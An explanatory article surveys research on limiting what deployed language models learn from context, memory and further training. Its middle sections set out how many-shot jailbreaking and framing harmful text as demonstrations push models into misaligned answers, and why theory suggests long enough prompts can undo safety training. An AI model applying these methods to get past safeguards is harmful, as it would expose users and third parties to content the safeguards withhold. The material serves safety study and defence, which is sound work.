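# Restricting what AI models learn in deployment and how far they generalize

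## How a deployed model keeps adapting, and what a restriction would change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which fragment is likely to come next. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service systems on such models. Some of these systems are agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term general-purpose AI for models that can perform a variety of tasks and have no single specialized function. Developers test a general-purpose model before they release it, but its behaviour then changes with what it reads in use, with records from earlier sessions and sometimes with further training. Users also make requests that no tester thought of. Restrictions on adaptation and generalization are deliberate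 limits that a developer places on how the model's behaviour changes after release, in the hope of making the system easier to control while it still does its job.

### Three ways a released model adapts

A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the model's many small processing units. Training adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, and they normally stay fixed after release. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents, and the results of tools it has used. If θ stands for the weights and c for the context, the model computes p(y | c, θ), the probability of each possible answer y. Apart from settings such as how much randomness to allow, anything that changes a released model's behaviour must do so by changing c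 or θ.

In-context learning means picking up a task or behaviour from the context, c, with no change to the model's weights. Suppose a shop puts the last ten resolved tickets in its customer-service assistant's context so that the assistant can match the house style. If an employee granted refunds after the deadline in several of those tickets, the assistant may start offering late refunds too, although nobody retrained the model or wrote a new rule. Each ticket works as a demonstration (or shot), an example for the model to imitate, whether or not anyone meant it as one. Harmful examples can work in the same way as harmless ones. The effect is temporary. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that a model processes a fixed amount of information within a session, its "context window", and by default keeps nothing once the session ends.

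Persistent memory gets around that limit by storing notes or records and feeding them back into later sessions. OpenAI's ChatGPT help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food; the assistant may take this into account when they later ask what to have for lunch. In the older version of the feature, ChatGPT wrote memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats without waiting for a request. Agents can store much more than user preferences. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) describes agents that revise their own "harness", meaning the software and text around the model: its standing instructions, accumulated memory, library of skills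 and the code that connects them. The model's weights don't change. Memory still affects the model through its context, but part of that context now comes from earlier sessions.

Further training changes θ itself. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Developers usually do it between releases, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done it much faster. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Cursor records which suggestions users accept or reject, trains the model on that record, and releases new versions frequently throughout the day. This is close to continual learning, in which a model's weights are updated after release using data from its deployment.

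Continual learning is still rare in large general-purpose models. According to Wilf-Townsend, no laboratory had released one that updates itself through everyday use as of the end of 2025. Retraining after every session costs too much, and fine-tuning on a handful of recent conversations tends to weaken a model's general abilities. Researchers are working on ways around both obstacles. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that edits its own weights without a training run.

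### Generalization

Generalization is the ability to handle inputs that the training data did not contain. Without it, a model could only repeat its training examples and would be of little use. The training data for the shop's assistant may not include a question in Welsh about this particular kettle from a customer who is also asking about a lost parcel, but the assistant will probably give a sensible reply. Inputs unlike the data a model was trained or tested on are called out-of-distribution, and a widely used assistant receives them constantly.

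The difficulty is that training settles what a model does on its training examples and leaves open how it extends that conduct elsewhere. A little notation from Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, makes the point exact. They suggest writing a claim about a capability as

f|_A ≈ g,

which reads "model f has capability g over domain A". Here g is the ideal function (correct addition, say, or correct application of a refund policy) and A is the set of inputs on which the model reliably matches it. A tester samples some inputs and infers that the match holds for others like them. Outside A the claim is silent. The model still produces an answer there, usually in the same fluent prose.

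Human intuition is a poor guide to where A ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system can excel at hard tests and fail at basic tasks. Anwar and colleagues similarly say that model capabilities have a different "shape" from human ones, so a model may perform very differently on two inputs that a person would find equally easy.

Untested behaviour also comes in two kinds, which call for different remedies. A model may reason badly in a new situation and make mistakes, or it may competently apply its skills to something its developer never wanted. The shop's assistant can draft a reply to an angry customer, and it can use the same ability to write a threatening letter to someone's neighbour. Conduct can carry over in the same way. In emergent misalignment, a model exposed to a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave harmfully in many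 other situations. Better reasoning would reduce the mistakes, but it would do nothing about the second kind of behaviour and might make it worse.

### What a test certifies

Most safety testing assumes that people will use the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this assumption with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. In the usual sequence, a developer trains CodeBot, freezes its weights, has evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, and releases it. The evaluators' report describes a model M, which users get until the next version. If CodeBot instead learns from its users, M becomes M′, then M″, and the report no longer describes the model they are using.

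The drift does not require an attacker. Suppose CodeBot refuses a request about a security flaw and the user objects, often truthfully, that they are a professional who needs the answer. Giving in after an objection tends to please users, so if the model updates on user satisfaction, thousands of such exchanges will weaken its refusals. The developer cannot simply shield the refusal behavior from these updates, because it is stored in the same weights that they alter.

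The CodeBot thought experiment covers only one of the ways a model adapts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sets aside memory and document retrieval because it considers them easier to repair. An operator can delete a bad document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a bad pattern from the weights. This is a fair distinction for repair, but an operator has to notice the bad document first, and a test result can stop applying even if the weights don't change. Evaluators test a model with contexts they write, not with six months of one customer's notes or the ten tickets that the shop's software will select next Tuesday. If p(y | c, θ) is what matters, keeping θ fixed certifies behaviour only for values of c that resemble the tested ones.

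So the case for restriction is that it keeps the system in use closer to the one evaluators examined. There is also a legal reason. Wilf-Townsend points out that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use the computing power spent on training to determine which models they cover, and this becomes a worse indicator of a model's abilities as the model gains new ones after training. Restriction cannot make the tests reliable, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release fails to predict usefulness or risk in practice, and the gap exists even for models that do not adapt.

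However, people want models to adapt. A CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and without some way of learning, it will repeat a mistake its user has already corrected many times. Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that the ability to learn from context makes models versatile but also leaves them open to manipulation through their prompts, so removing the weakness may severely undermine that ability.

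### The 2024 agenda and its "knobs"

The question of whether developers could deliberately reduce a model's adaptation, and with what downsides, comes in this form from a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues. The agenda lists 18 unsolved challenges in language model safety and more than 200 related questions.

Researchers can observe in-context learning but haven't settled how it works. One theory is that it is sophisticated pattern-matching, in which the examples in the context help the model recognize which of the tasks it learned in training to perform. Another is that training built a learning procedure into the weights, and the model runs that procedure on whatever examples it reads (this is called mesa-optimization). The difference matters for control because a developer could in principle list the model's abilities if context only selects among existing ones, but not if the model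 has a general procedure for learning new ones.

Anwar and colleagues ask how each stage of training affects in-context learning and whether that understanding could yield ways to "modulate" its strength. They do not conclude that it should be removed. There were already hints that its strength is adjustable, because instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of following instructions, seemed to make the context less likely to override what models had learnt earlier. They also raise the longer-term worry that agents with external memory may become lifelong learners, whose abilities and aims shift over months of use with no one able to assure that they remain safe.

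The word "knobs" comes from the agenda's discussion of safety-performance trade-offs, cases where a gain in safety costs some performance. These are ordinary in engineering. A controller that must withstand the worst possible disturbance will do less well on an average day. Anwar and colleagues prefer this term to the more common "alignment tax", partly because a tax suggests that whoever pays it will get alignment in return. They name several things a developer might turn up or down:

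- The interface, meaning what a system can sense and what it can act on. A model without access to email cannot send any, though users may find ways around such limits.
- Knowledge. A developer might build "savants" that excel in some fields and remain selectively ignorant of others, such as weapons. The risk is that ignorance spreads and weakens the model more broadly.
- Agency. Telling an agent how to do a task, and not just what to achieve, rules out unpleasant surprises along with inventive solutions.

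Whether such trade-offs are unavoidable was an open question in 2024. Anwar and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, a method of training a model against written principles, as a case where safety and performance improved together, but they also cite arguments by Millière and others that the conflict is fundamental. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a more recent statement of research priorities, states that designing safe systems will always require some trade-offs with useful capabilities, though a better understanding of which capabilities do harm can reduce those trade-offs. It also gives a different list of properties to limit, namely autonomy, generality and intelligence. A robotic lawn mower is highly autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field.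 Both are easy to control, while the systems that are hardest to control combine all three properties. A developer might therefore need to limit only one of them, and might choose the one the task needs least.

### How to judge a restriction

Three tests apply to every restriction: how much unwanted behaviour it removes, how much it impairs legitimate use, and whether the model regains the restricted ability in another way.

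Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge or skills, and it is easy to overstate how much has been removed. Researchers measure unlearning on a forget set, the data whose influence they want to remove. A low score there can mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but does not display it. Anwar and colleagues warn that ordinary benchmarks cannot distinguish these cases, and that safety training often suppresses a capability without removing it. A good test of removal therefore includes people who try hard to bring the behaviour out.

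Utility loss is the legitimate performance lost when a restriction is applied. A model that refused every request would pass any test of removal, so a removal score means little without a measure of utility loss. In unlearning, the retain set is the data on which the model must keep its performance. Its contents matter because a model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous pathogens may write poetry as well as before but fail to answer a nurse's question about infection. Only tests on topics close to the removed knowledge will show that failure. Utility loss also depends on the setting, since removing medical answers affects an assistant for doctors differently from one for the general public.

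A restricted capability can return largely by the same routes through which models adapt, so those are the main routes to check. Text in the context can supply knowledge that is missing from the weights, which is why researchers distinguish closed-book tests, where the model must rely on its weights alone, from open-book tests, where it also receives relevant text. Further training can also restore the knowledge, a process researchers call relearning. And a user may split a forbidden task into parts that each look innocent. How much each route matters depends on who can use it. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are free to download, but the customers of a company that keeps its weights private may not be able to.

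The restrictions act in different places, so they differ in which of these routes they leave open. In the table below, "scoping" means making a general model answer only requests within an approved domain.

| Restriction | Where it acts | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening in-context learning | Weights, which govern the use of context | Imitation of harmful examples in the prompt |
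| Limiting session length, memory and untrusted text | Context and memory | Gradual drift, and manipulation through documents or stored notes |
| Freezing the weights | Weights | Departure from the version that evaluators tested |
| Unlearning | Weights | Use of dangerous knowledge the model already has |
| Filtering what the model learns from | Training data | Acquisition of that knowledge in the first place |
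| Building narrow models | Training data and domain | Abilities beyond one kind of task |
| Scoping | Domain | Answers to requests outside the approved purpose |
| Limiting generalization | Training data and weights | Spread of narrow lessons to unrelated situations, and overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs |

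## How context changes a model's behaviour, and why that is hard to rule out

Ten resolved tickets can teach a shop's assistant a house style, and a few hundred demonstrations can override part of a model's safety training. Anthropic measured this second effect in 2024 on the models of the time. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of demonstrations of behaviour that it normally refused, and recorded how often it complied with the next request. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.) Five demonstrations had no effect, but 256 had a consistent effect on tasks ranging from insulting a user to producing violent or deceitful content.

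The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the contexts reached nearly 70,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough to change the answers of all five models compared, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Those models are old now, and the exact counts may not hold for their successors, but the finding that harmful answers increase with longer contexts is more likely to hold.

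### The many-shot power law

Success rates are a blunt measure. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand and another with a probability of one in a million will both look like zero in a test of fifty prompts. Anil and colleagues therefore looked at the probability that the model assigned to the harmful answer, and averaged its negative logarithm. On this scale 0 means certainty, 1 means a probability of about 37%, and 8 means about one in 3,000. Writing L(n) for the value after n demonstrations, they found

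L(n) = C·n^(−α) + K.

C is the intercept, which sets how unlikely the harmful answer is when the context holds hardly any demonstrations. The exponent, α, measures the speed of in-context learning, meaning how fast that unlikelihood falls as demonstrations are added. K is a floor on the unlikelihood, so if K is above zero, the harmful answer never becomes certain, however long the context grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes and α sets its slope.

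Curves of the same form also fitted tasks unrelated to harm, including logic problems, trivia and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to bad examples. If the same circuits in the model produce both jailbreaking and useful in-context learning, a developer will struggle to disable one and keep the other. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents on many tasks, so they learned faster from harmful demonstrations as well as useful ones.

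Safety training changed the intercept but left the exponent roughly the same. This held for both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains it on ratings of its own answers. It held even when the training data included many-shot prompts. The floor, K, did not shift significantly either.

Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5, K is 0 and C is 8. With one demonstration, the harmful answer has a probability of about one in 3,000. With 64 demonstrations, L is 8/√64 = 1 and the probability is 37%. Now suppose that safety training doubles C to 16. With one demonstration, the probability drops to about one in nine million, so a tester who uses short prompts will report a large improvement. But 256 demonstrations bring the probability back to 37%, because 16/√256 is also 1. The training made the attack four times as long but did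 not prevent it. In general, doubling C multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 2^(1/α). This factor is 16 when the exponent α is 0.25, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero, which is why Anil and colleagues would ideally bring the exponent close to zero.

A delay may still be useful. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a product with a fixed context limit, though they also found that combining demonstrations with another kind of jailbreak could lower the intercept again. Context limits have also risen. During 2023 the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. A prompt four times as long as the longest in their study would be about 280,000 tokens, which is more than Claude 2's limit of 100,000 but a small fraction of 10 million.

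### Emergent misalignment from context

In the many-shot study, the demonstrations and the final request were mostly of the same kind. Emergent misalignment is more worrying because bad examples on one subject affect a model's behaviour on others. Researchers first observed it in models whose weights they had altered. Afonin and colleagues then found that narrow examples in the context can also produce it. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and showed that telling a model to prioritise the context strengthens the effect.

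That explanation treats everything in the context alike. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that a worked example, a retrieved document and a record of the model's earlier answers all appear in the same context window but serve different purposes. Earlier experiments had presented the harmful text only as examples to imitate, so their results could not show whether the misalignment came from reading the text or from the implicit invitation to continue it.

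In an experiment from August 2026, Liu and colleagues held the harmful text fixed and changed only how they presented it. Each context contained eight pieces of reckless advice, all on personal finance or all on extreme sports. The advice appeared either as the assistant's own past answers, in a pattern for the model to continue, or as third-party documents to consult. The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64 questions, most of them on other subjects, and repeated the comparison with ten separate sets of advice for each domain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

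Presenting advice as behaviour to continue (demonstrations) raised the rate of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. When the model read the same advice as evidence (documents), the rate stayed below 1%. The rate was higher with demonstrations than with documents for all twenty sets of advice, by 11 to 44 points. The gap remained when all questions close to money, physical risk, medicine or crime were removed. On the other 35 questions, 28.6% of answers were misaligned after finance demonstrations, compared with 1.1% after documents. One of these questions was from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off existing friends to force a "sink-or-swim" adjustment after reading the demonstrations, but suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community after reading the documents.

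A further test varied the documents and the instruction separately. Harmful documents with no invitation to continue produced almost no misalignment, and the same was true of safe documents of matching length with an explicit instruction to follow their pattern. Harmful documents with that instruction produced 54.3% misalignment in both domains. Substantial misalignment therefore required both a harmful pattern and a reason for the model to treat it as its own.

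The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap for finance, and it mostly did not follow an instruction to continue the pattern when the harmful text arrived as tool output. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. In Gemini, the finance gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts, because the model refused more often. A simple reading of the power law would predict a larger gap with more examples, so this result is a reason not to extend the 2024 curve to every model and every kind of misbehaviour.

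The finding applies to how a deployed system's software assembles the context. The shop's software could insert old tickets as examples of how to reply or as records to look up. Liu and colleagues tested a similar setup with a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the context. When the collection contained harmful finance documents and the questions were about finance, 1.0% of answers were unsafe if the model received the documents as neutral evidence, and 18.8% if it received them as a pattern to continue. For sports, the figures were 2.6% and 54.5%. Spread to unrelated subjects was much weaker in this setting, at 4.5% against 0% for finance, a difference that was not statistically significant.

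### The argument that a long enough prompt will work

Experiments can only find failures in the models and prompts that people test. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Within their simplified mathematical framework, if training makes a bad behaviour rare but does not eliminate it, some prompt will bring it out, and that prompt need not be very long.

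They begin by treating a language model as a mixture. Its training text came from many sources, some polite and some abusive, so one can write the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text as

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and w is the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. Safety training makes w small. A prompt then changes the balance, because the model's next sentence depends on which component would have been more likely to produce the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component after a prompt s are

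[w / (1 − w)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

The first factor is the odds of the bad component against the good one before the model reads the prompt. The second measures the evidence from the prompt, and it can be very large if the text is typical of the bad component and rare in the good one.

Suppose the odds of the bad behaviour start at one in a million and each example in the context doubles them. After ten examples they are about one in a thousand. After 20 they are roughly even, since 20 doublings multiply them by 1,048,576, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour. If better safety training cut the starting odds to one in a billion, an attacker would need only ten more examples to reach even odds. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically as the starting odds fall, so a thousandfold improvement in a short test makes an attack only slightly harder.

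Wolf and colleagues' main theorem is a more careful version of this sum. Their guarantee needs a prompt of

(1/β)·(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. Here β is the least amount of evidence that each further sentence supplies on average, measured so that a sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, and ε is how closely the whole model must come to match the bad component's score for behaviour. For two behaviours in Meta's LLaMA models, they estimate that log(1/w) lies between about 18 and 30 and β between about 5 and 20. With ε set to 0.1, the extremes of those ranges give prompts of between about one and seven sentences. In an experiment on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, they estimated that the change should come at about three sentences, and the model's behaviour did turn at a similar length.

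In this framework, the usual precautions lengthen the prompt needed to draw out bad behaviour but don't prevent such a prompt from working. If the developer places a protective instruction at the start of the context, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that instruction. If the model writes several answers and a filter picks the best behaved, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. Conversation helps the developer somewhat more, because a model's refusal of an early request becomes part of the context and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. The user then has to supply more text to overcome it.

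Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger for the safety-trained Llama 2 than for the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training made the bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from the good, in which case each sentence of a hostile prompt would carry more evidence.

### Whether real models behave this way

A mixture that updates by Bayes' rule is a picture of a language model, and it could be a poor one. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested it by deriving the learning curve that an ideal Bayesian learner would follow and comparing it with the curves of real models. In their formula, the probability of the next example after n demonstrations is

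p(n) = (r₁·q₁^(kn+1) + r₀·q₀^(kn+1)) / (r₁·q₁^(kn) + r₀·q₀^(kn)).

Here r₁ is the prior weight of the demonstrated task, and q₁ is the probability that this task gives to such an example. The corresponding values for the alternatives are r₀ and q₀, and k measures how much the model learns from each demonstration. If q₁ is larger than q₀, the demonstrated task's terms dominate as n grows, so p(n) approaches q₁ for any r₁ above zero.

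This gives a developer three things to change. Reducing r₁ only postpones the behaviour, reducing k slows the learning, and reducing q₁ lowers the maximum level the behaviour can reach. Arora and colleagues compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version and found that tuning had mainly reduced the prior. With enough demonstrations, both versions ended up treating the unsafe task as the one at hand. Earlier researchers whom they cite, including Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), had already seen the result in practice, finding that in-context learning can bring back behaviours that fine-tuning had suppressed.

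Smaller experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that this depends partly on how much training a developer applies. They trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known random processes, then fine-tuned them to favour one process and suppress the rest. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other processes mostly intact. Larger amounts reduced that knowledge as well. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs reduced it more than training on good examples alone, but also damaged the models' grasp of the favoured process. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may leave the underlying abilities intact because companies use so little computing power for it compared with the original training.

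On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the Bayesian curve fitted about as well as three others, including the power law of Anil and colleagues. It predicted best on the artificial data when Arora and colleagues fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and extrapolated to the rest. They conclude that the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but say they have not proved that the models are Bayesian.

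How much safety training helps depends on which curve applies. Suppose training squares the earlier starting odds of one in a million, reducing them to one in a million million and doubling their negative logarithm. In the Bayesian example, the number of demonstrations needed for even odds doubles, from 20 to 40. Under the power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the intercept quadruples the number needed for any given probability. Under either curve, a long enough prompt can overcome any finite intercept, apart from whatever limit the floor K provides.

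### What a prompt could make a model compute

Wolf and colleagues' argument concerns behaviour that a model already has some tendency to show. Separate theoretical work examines whether the right input could make a fixed transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, do anything at all. A transformer's central component is attention, a calculation in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. An attention head is one unit that performs this calculation.

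Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given a suitable prefix before its input. They also derived bounds on how long the prefix must be to reach a given precision. The prefix steers the calculation much as a change to the weights would, so in principle freezing the weights does not fix what the model computes. *Ask, and it shall be given* similarly proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

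Both results are about what can exist, so they don't automatically apply to the models that companies release, such as Claude or Gemini. Hsu and Lai (2026) observe in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that earlier universality proofs depend on particular weights, which training is not guaranteed to find or come close to.

Hsu and Lai remove that assumption in a simple case. They take a transformer with a single layer and random weights, which nobody has trained on anything, and show that it can almost always approximate any function from a broad class of reasonably smooth ones. To do this they construct a "soft prompt", a list of number vectors that goes in where the model's encoding of words would normally go. The soft prompt makes the attention calculation imitate a standard statistical method. Given known values yᵢ of the function at points xᵢ, that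 method estimates the value at a new point x as

Σ yᵢ·exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²),

an average in which nearby points count most. The number h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Attention already computes weighted averages with exponential weights, so a well-chosen prompt can make the two formulas nearly agree.

This shows that control through the input does not come only from what a model learned in training. But the theorem is far from a practical jailbreak, because the soft prompt contains the function's values at many points, so whoever builds it must already have most of the answer. Precision can also require a long prompt. For the smoothest functions the theorem covers, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the number of vectors in the prompt and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Halving the error takes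 about four times as many vectors when d is 2, and about 64 times as many when d is 10.

Ordinary users cannot enter vectors of this kind. They type words, and there are far fewer possible sequences of words than lists of numbers. A survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), notes that researchers have not yet explored how well prompting works for discrete functions. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can feed it any vectors, so these results matter more for openly released models than for those behind a company's interface.

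### Millière's conclusion

Millière draws the strongest conclusion from this kind of evidence, that safety and in-context learning are in conflict. The argument rests on the theory that in-context learning is mesa-optimization, a learning procedure inside the model. Several studies have found that small transformers can carry out something like gradient descent, the standard method for training weights, while they process a prompt. On this view, the context acts as temporary fine-tuning, and each demonstration works like a training step. Real fine-tuning can undo safety training quickly. In one study Millière cites, fine-tuning on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs made a model violate its rules in over 99% of new tests. If demonstrations in the context have a similar effect, they should also be able to undo safety training.

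Explaining how instructions work without examples takes a further step. Millière suggests, more tentatively, that certain phrases evoke a character or type of speaker from the model's training text, and that the learning procedure then takes that speaker's behaviour as its target. Developers also train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims sometimes conflict. For example, a prompt can make refusing a harmful request look unkind or unhelpful.

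On this account, longer contexts make a model both more useful and more vulnerable. Companies often justify keeping a model's weights private on safety grounds, but Millière argues that if prompts can do much of what fine-tuning does, private weights offer less protection than they appear to, and their advantage over public weights will shrink as contexts get longer.

The conflict is a strong hypothesis but remains unproven. Most of the evidence for mesa-optimization comes from small models on simple problems, as Millière acknowledges. Even if large models use the same mechanism, not every form of it need respond equally to harmful and harmless material. A person may use one ability to learn both chess openings and card tricks, yet refuse to learn how to pick pockets. Whether training can make a model similarly selective is an empirical question.

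### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

The Bayesian calculation assumes that every new example brings as much evidence as the last. That holds if the examples are independent, as Arora and colleagues assume in deriving their curve. Real examples overlap, so the twentieth refund ticket gives the shop's assistant less evidence than the first. Suppose that the first example doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by √2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on, with each example half as informative as the one before. Infinitely many examples would then multiply the odds by only 4. Odds that start at one in a million would never rise above four in a million, however long the prompt.

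Wolf and colleagues need each further sentence to add at least β of evidence on average, however long the prompt becomes, though they do not need full independence. They note that if β decays with length, the required prompt length may grow differently. It can grow very fast. If the first example doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by the square root of 2, the third by the cube root of 2, and so on, the odds become even only after about 250 million examples. A theorem that guarantees success for a "long enough" prompt would still be true of such a model, but it would be of no practical use to an attacker.

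The length of a prompt therefore matters as much as whether one exists. Wolf and colleagues estimate that the prompts need only a few sentences, which is worrying. However, nobody can extract the bad component from a model, so they measured these lengths using a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The behaviours they tested, such as being disagreeable, were also mild by the standards of misuse. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, whereas most serious misuse needs long and accurate answers.

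The condition of "non-zero probability" is also stricter than it first appears. The theorem requires a component with non-zero weight that keeps behaving badly after any prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest of the model. Almost any language model gives some tiny probability to almost any sentence, so a model might produce an abusive sentence by accident once in a billion tries without containing anything like a persistent abusive character. Whether training leaves such a component behind depends on the model, and the experiments with Llama suggest that it often did in models of that generation.

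These proofs start from assumptions about how the model responds to its context, so they don't rule out a model with weaker in-context learning. In the power law, weaker learning would mean a smaller exponent or a higher floor. In Arora and colleagues' formula, it would mean a smaller k or q₁, and in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a β that is small or fades as the prompt grows. A developer who achieved any of these would have changed the assumptions and weakened the discouraging conclusions. Hsu and Lai's result is harder to avoid because it holds even without training, but it requires direct access to the model's internal inputs.

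The theory cannot establish whether a developer can weaken a model's response to harmful demonstrations while keeping its response to useful ones. Three models showed no gap in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, which is encouraging because all three still learn from context in ordinary use. But each context in that comparison held only eight examples, and nobody had optimized the contexts to defeat a particular model. Eight examples may be too few to reveal a weakness, since Claude 2.0 also looked safe at five demonstrations but not at much larger numbers.

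## Weakening in-context learning inside the model

A developer who worries about bad examples in the context can try to make the model learn less from them. Researchers have tried methods ranging from blocking in-context learning of a single task to weakening the model's whole ability to learn from context. The narrow methods have the clearest results, but many of those results come from classification tasks, and nearly all come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

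### Blocking one task

In *ICLGuard*, Si, Backes and Zhang (2024) designed a method for owners who let people use their model but want to forbid certain tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a political group's tweets. Users could get models of the time to do such tasks by showing them a few labelled examples. Si and colleagues tried to stop this from working for the forbidden task while keeping it effective for all others.

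Their method freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on module. They mainly used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a correction to a weight matrix W₀, so that an input x produces

h = W₀x + BAx.

Training changes only B and A, which are long, thin matrices. With the rank of 8 that Si and colleagues chose, the module for a 5,000 by 5,000 W₀ has 80,000 numbers to train, while the 25 million numbers in W₀ stay frozen. An owner can therefore train a new module with little compute when the rules change.

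The training minimizes the sum of three losses, which are measures of how far the model is from what the owner wants:

L = L_D + L_M + L_U.

The disable loss, L_D, makes demonstrations useless for the blocked task. The owner collects 100 inputs from that task and pairs them with 40 different sets of 16 demonstrations. The module then learns to reproduce the original model's output, except that every valid label, such as "positive" or "negative", gets a probability of zero.

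The maintenance loss, L_M, preserves in-context learning on other tasks. Nobody can list all of those tasks, so the original model generates random text, which the owner arranges as demonstrations with random labels. The guarded model learns to respond to them as the original does. The utility loss, L_U, keeps the guarded model's internal representations of ordinary prompts without demonstrations close to the original's.

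When Si and colleagues blocked sentiment classification of financial news with the disable loss alone, accuracy at sorting news by topic fell by 67 percentage points. Adding the two extra losses reduced the drop to 8 points. The table gives LLaMA-13B's percentage accuracy after they blocked each of four tasks in turn.

| Task blocked | Financial sentiment | Film-review sentiment | Question type (TREC) | News topic |
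|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 93 | 70 | 90 |
| Financial sentiment | 31 | 80 | 68 | 82 |
| Film-review sentiment | 71 | 41 | 68 | 88 |
| Question type (TREC) | 76 | 93 | 13 | 89 |
| News topic | 62 | 92 | 71 | 21 |

Blocking was most selective for TREC, a task that sorts questions into six types. Accuracy on TREC fell from 70% to 13%, slightly worse than guessing, while the other tasks stayed at 76%, 93% and 89%. The two sentiment tasks were harder to separate. Blocking either one lowered accuracy on the other by 9 to 13 points, probably because both use the labels "positive" and "negative". Blocking news topics also lowered accuracy on financial sentiment by 18 points, which shared labels cannot explain.

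Results were worse for OPT-13B and Cerebras-13B. When Si and colleagues blocked financial sentiment in these models, accuracy on news topics fell by 48 and 40 points, respectively. They suggest that small changes easily disrupt performance on the news data because it resembles what the two models saw in training. Changing the prompt also weakened the block. With 4 demonstrations instead of 16, accuracy on the blocked financial task rose from 31% to 52%, compared with 80% before the block.

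Most of this evidence comes from classification tasks with 100 test examples each. In one test of generation, Si and colleagues blocked English-to-German translation, and the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation) fell from 18.2 to 1.3. The method needs samples of what the owner wants to block, so it cannot protect against unforeseen behaviour. It is also designed to preserve the model's response to prompts without demonstrations. This limitation mattered less in 2024, when the model scored only 7.2 on the translation task from an instruction alone, but current models can do most such tasks from an instruction.

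### Falling back on the answer without context

An owner who cannot list the tasks to block may still be able to limit the damage from a bad context. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec et al., 2026) treats the model's zero-shot answer, the one it gives with no added context, as a safe baseline. Developers have tested that behaviour much more thoroughly than they could test every context a user might supply. The aim is to let context improve performance freely but limit how far it can push performance below the baseline.

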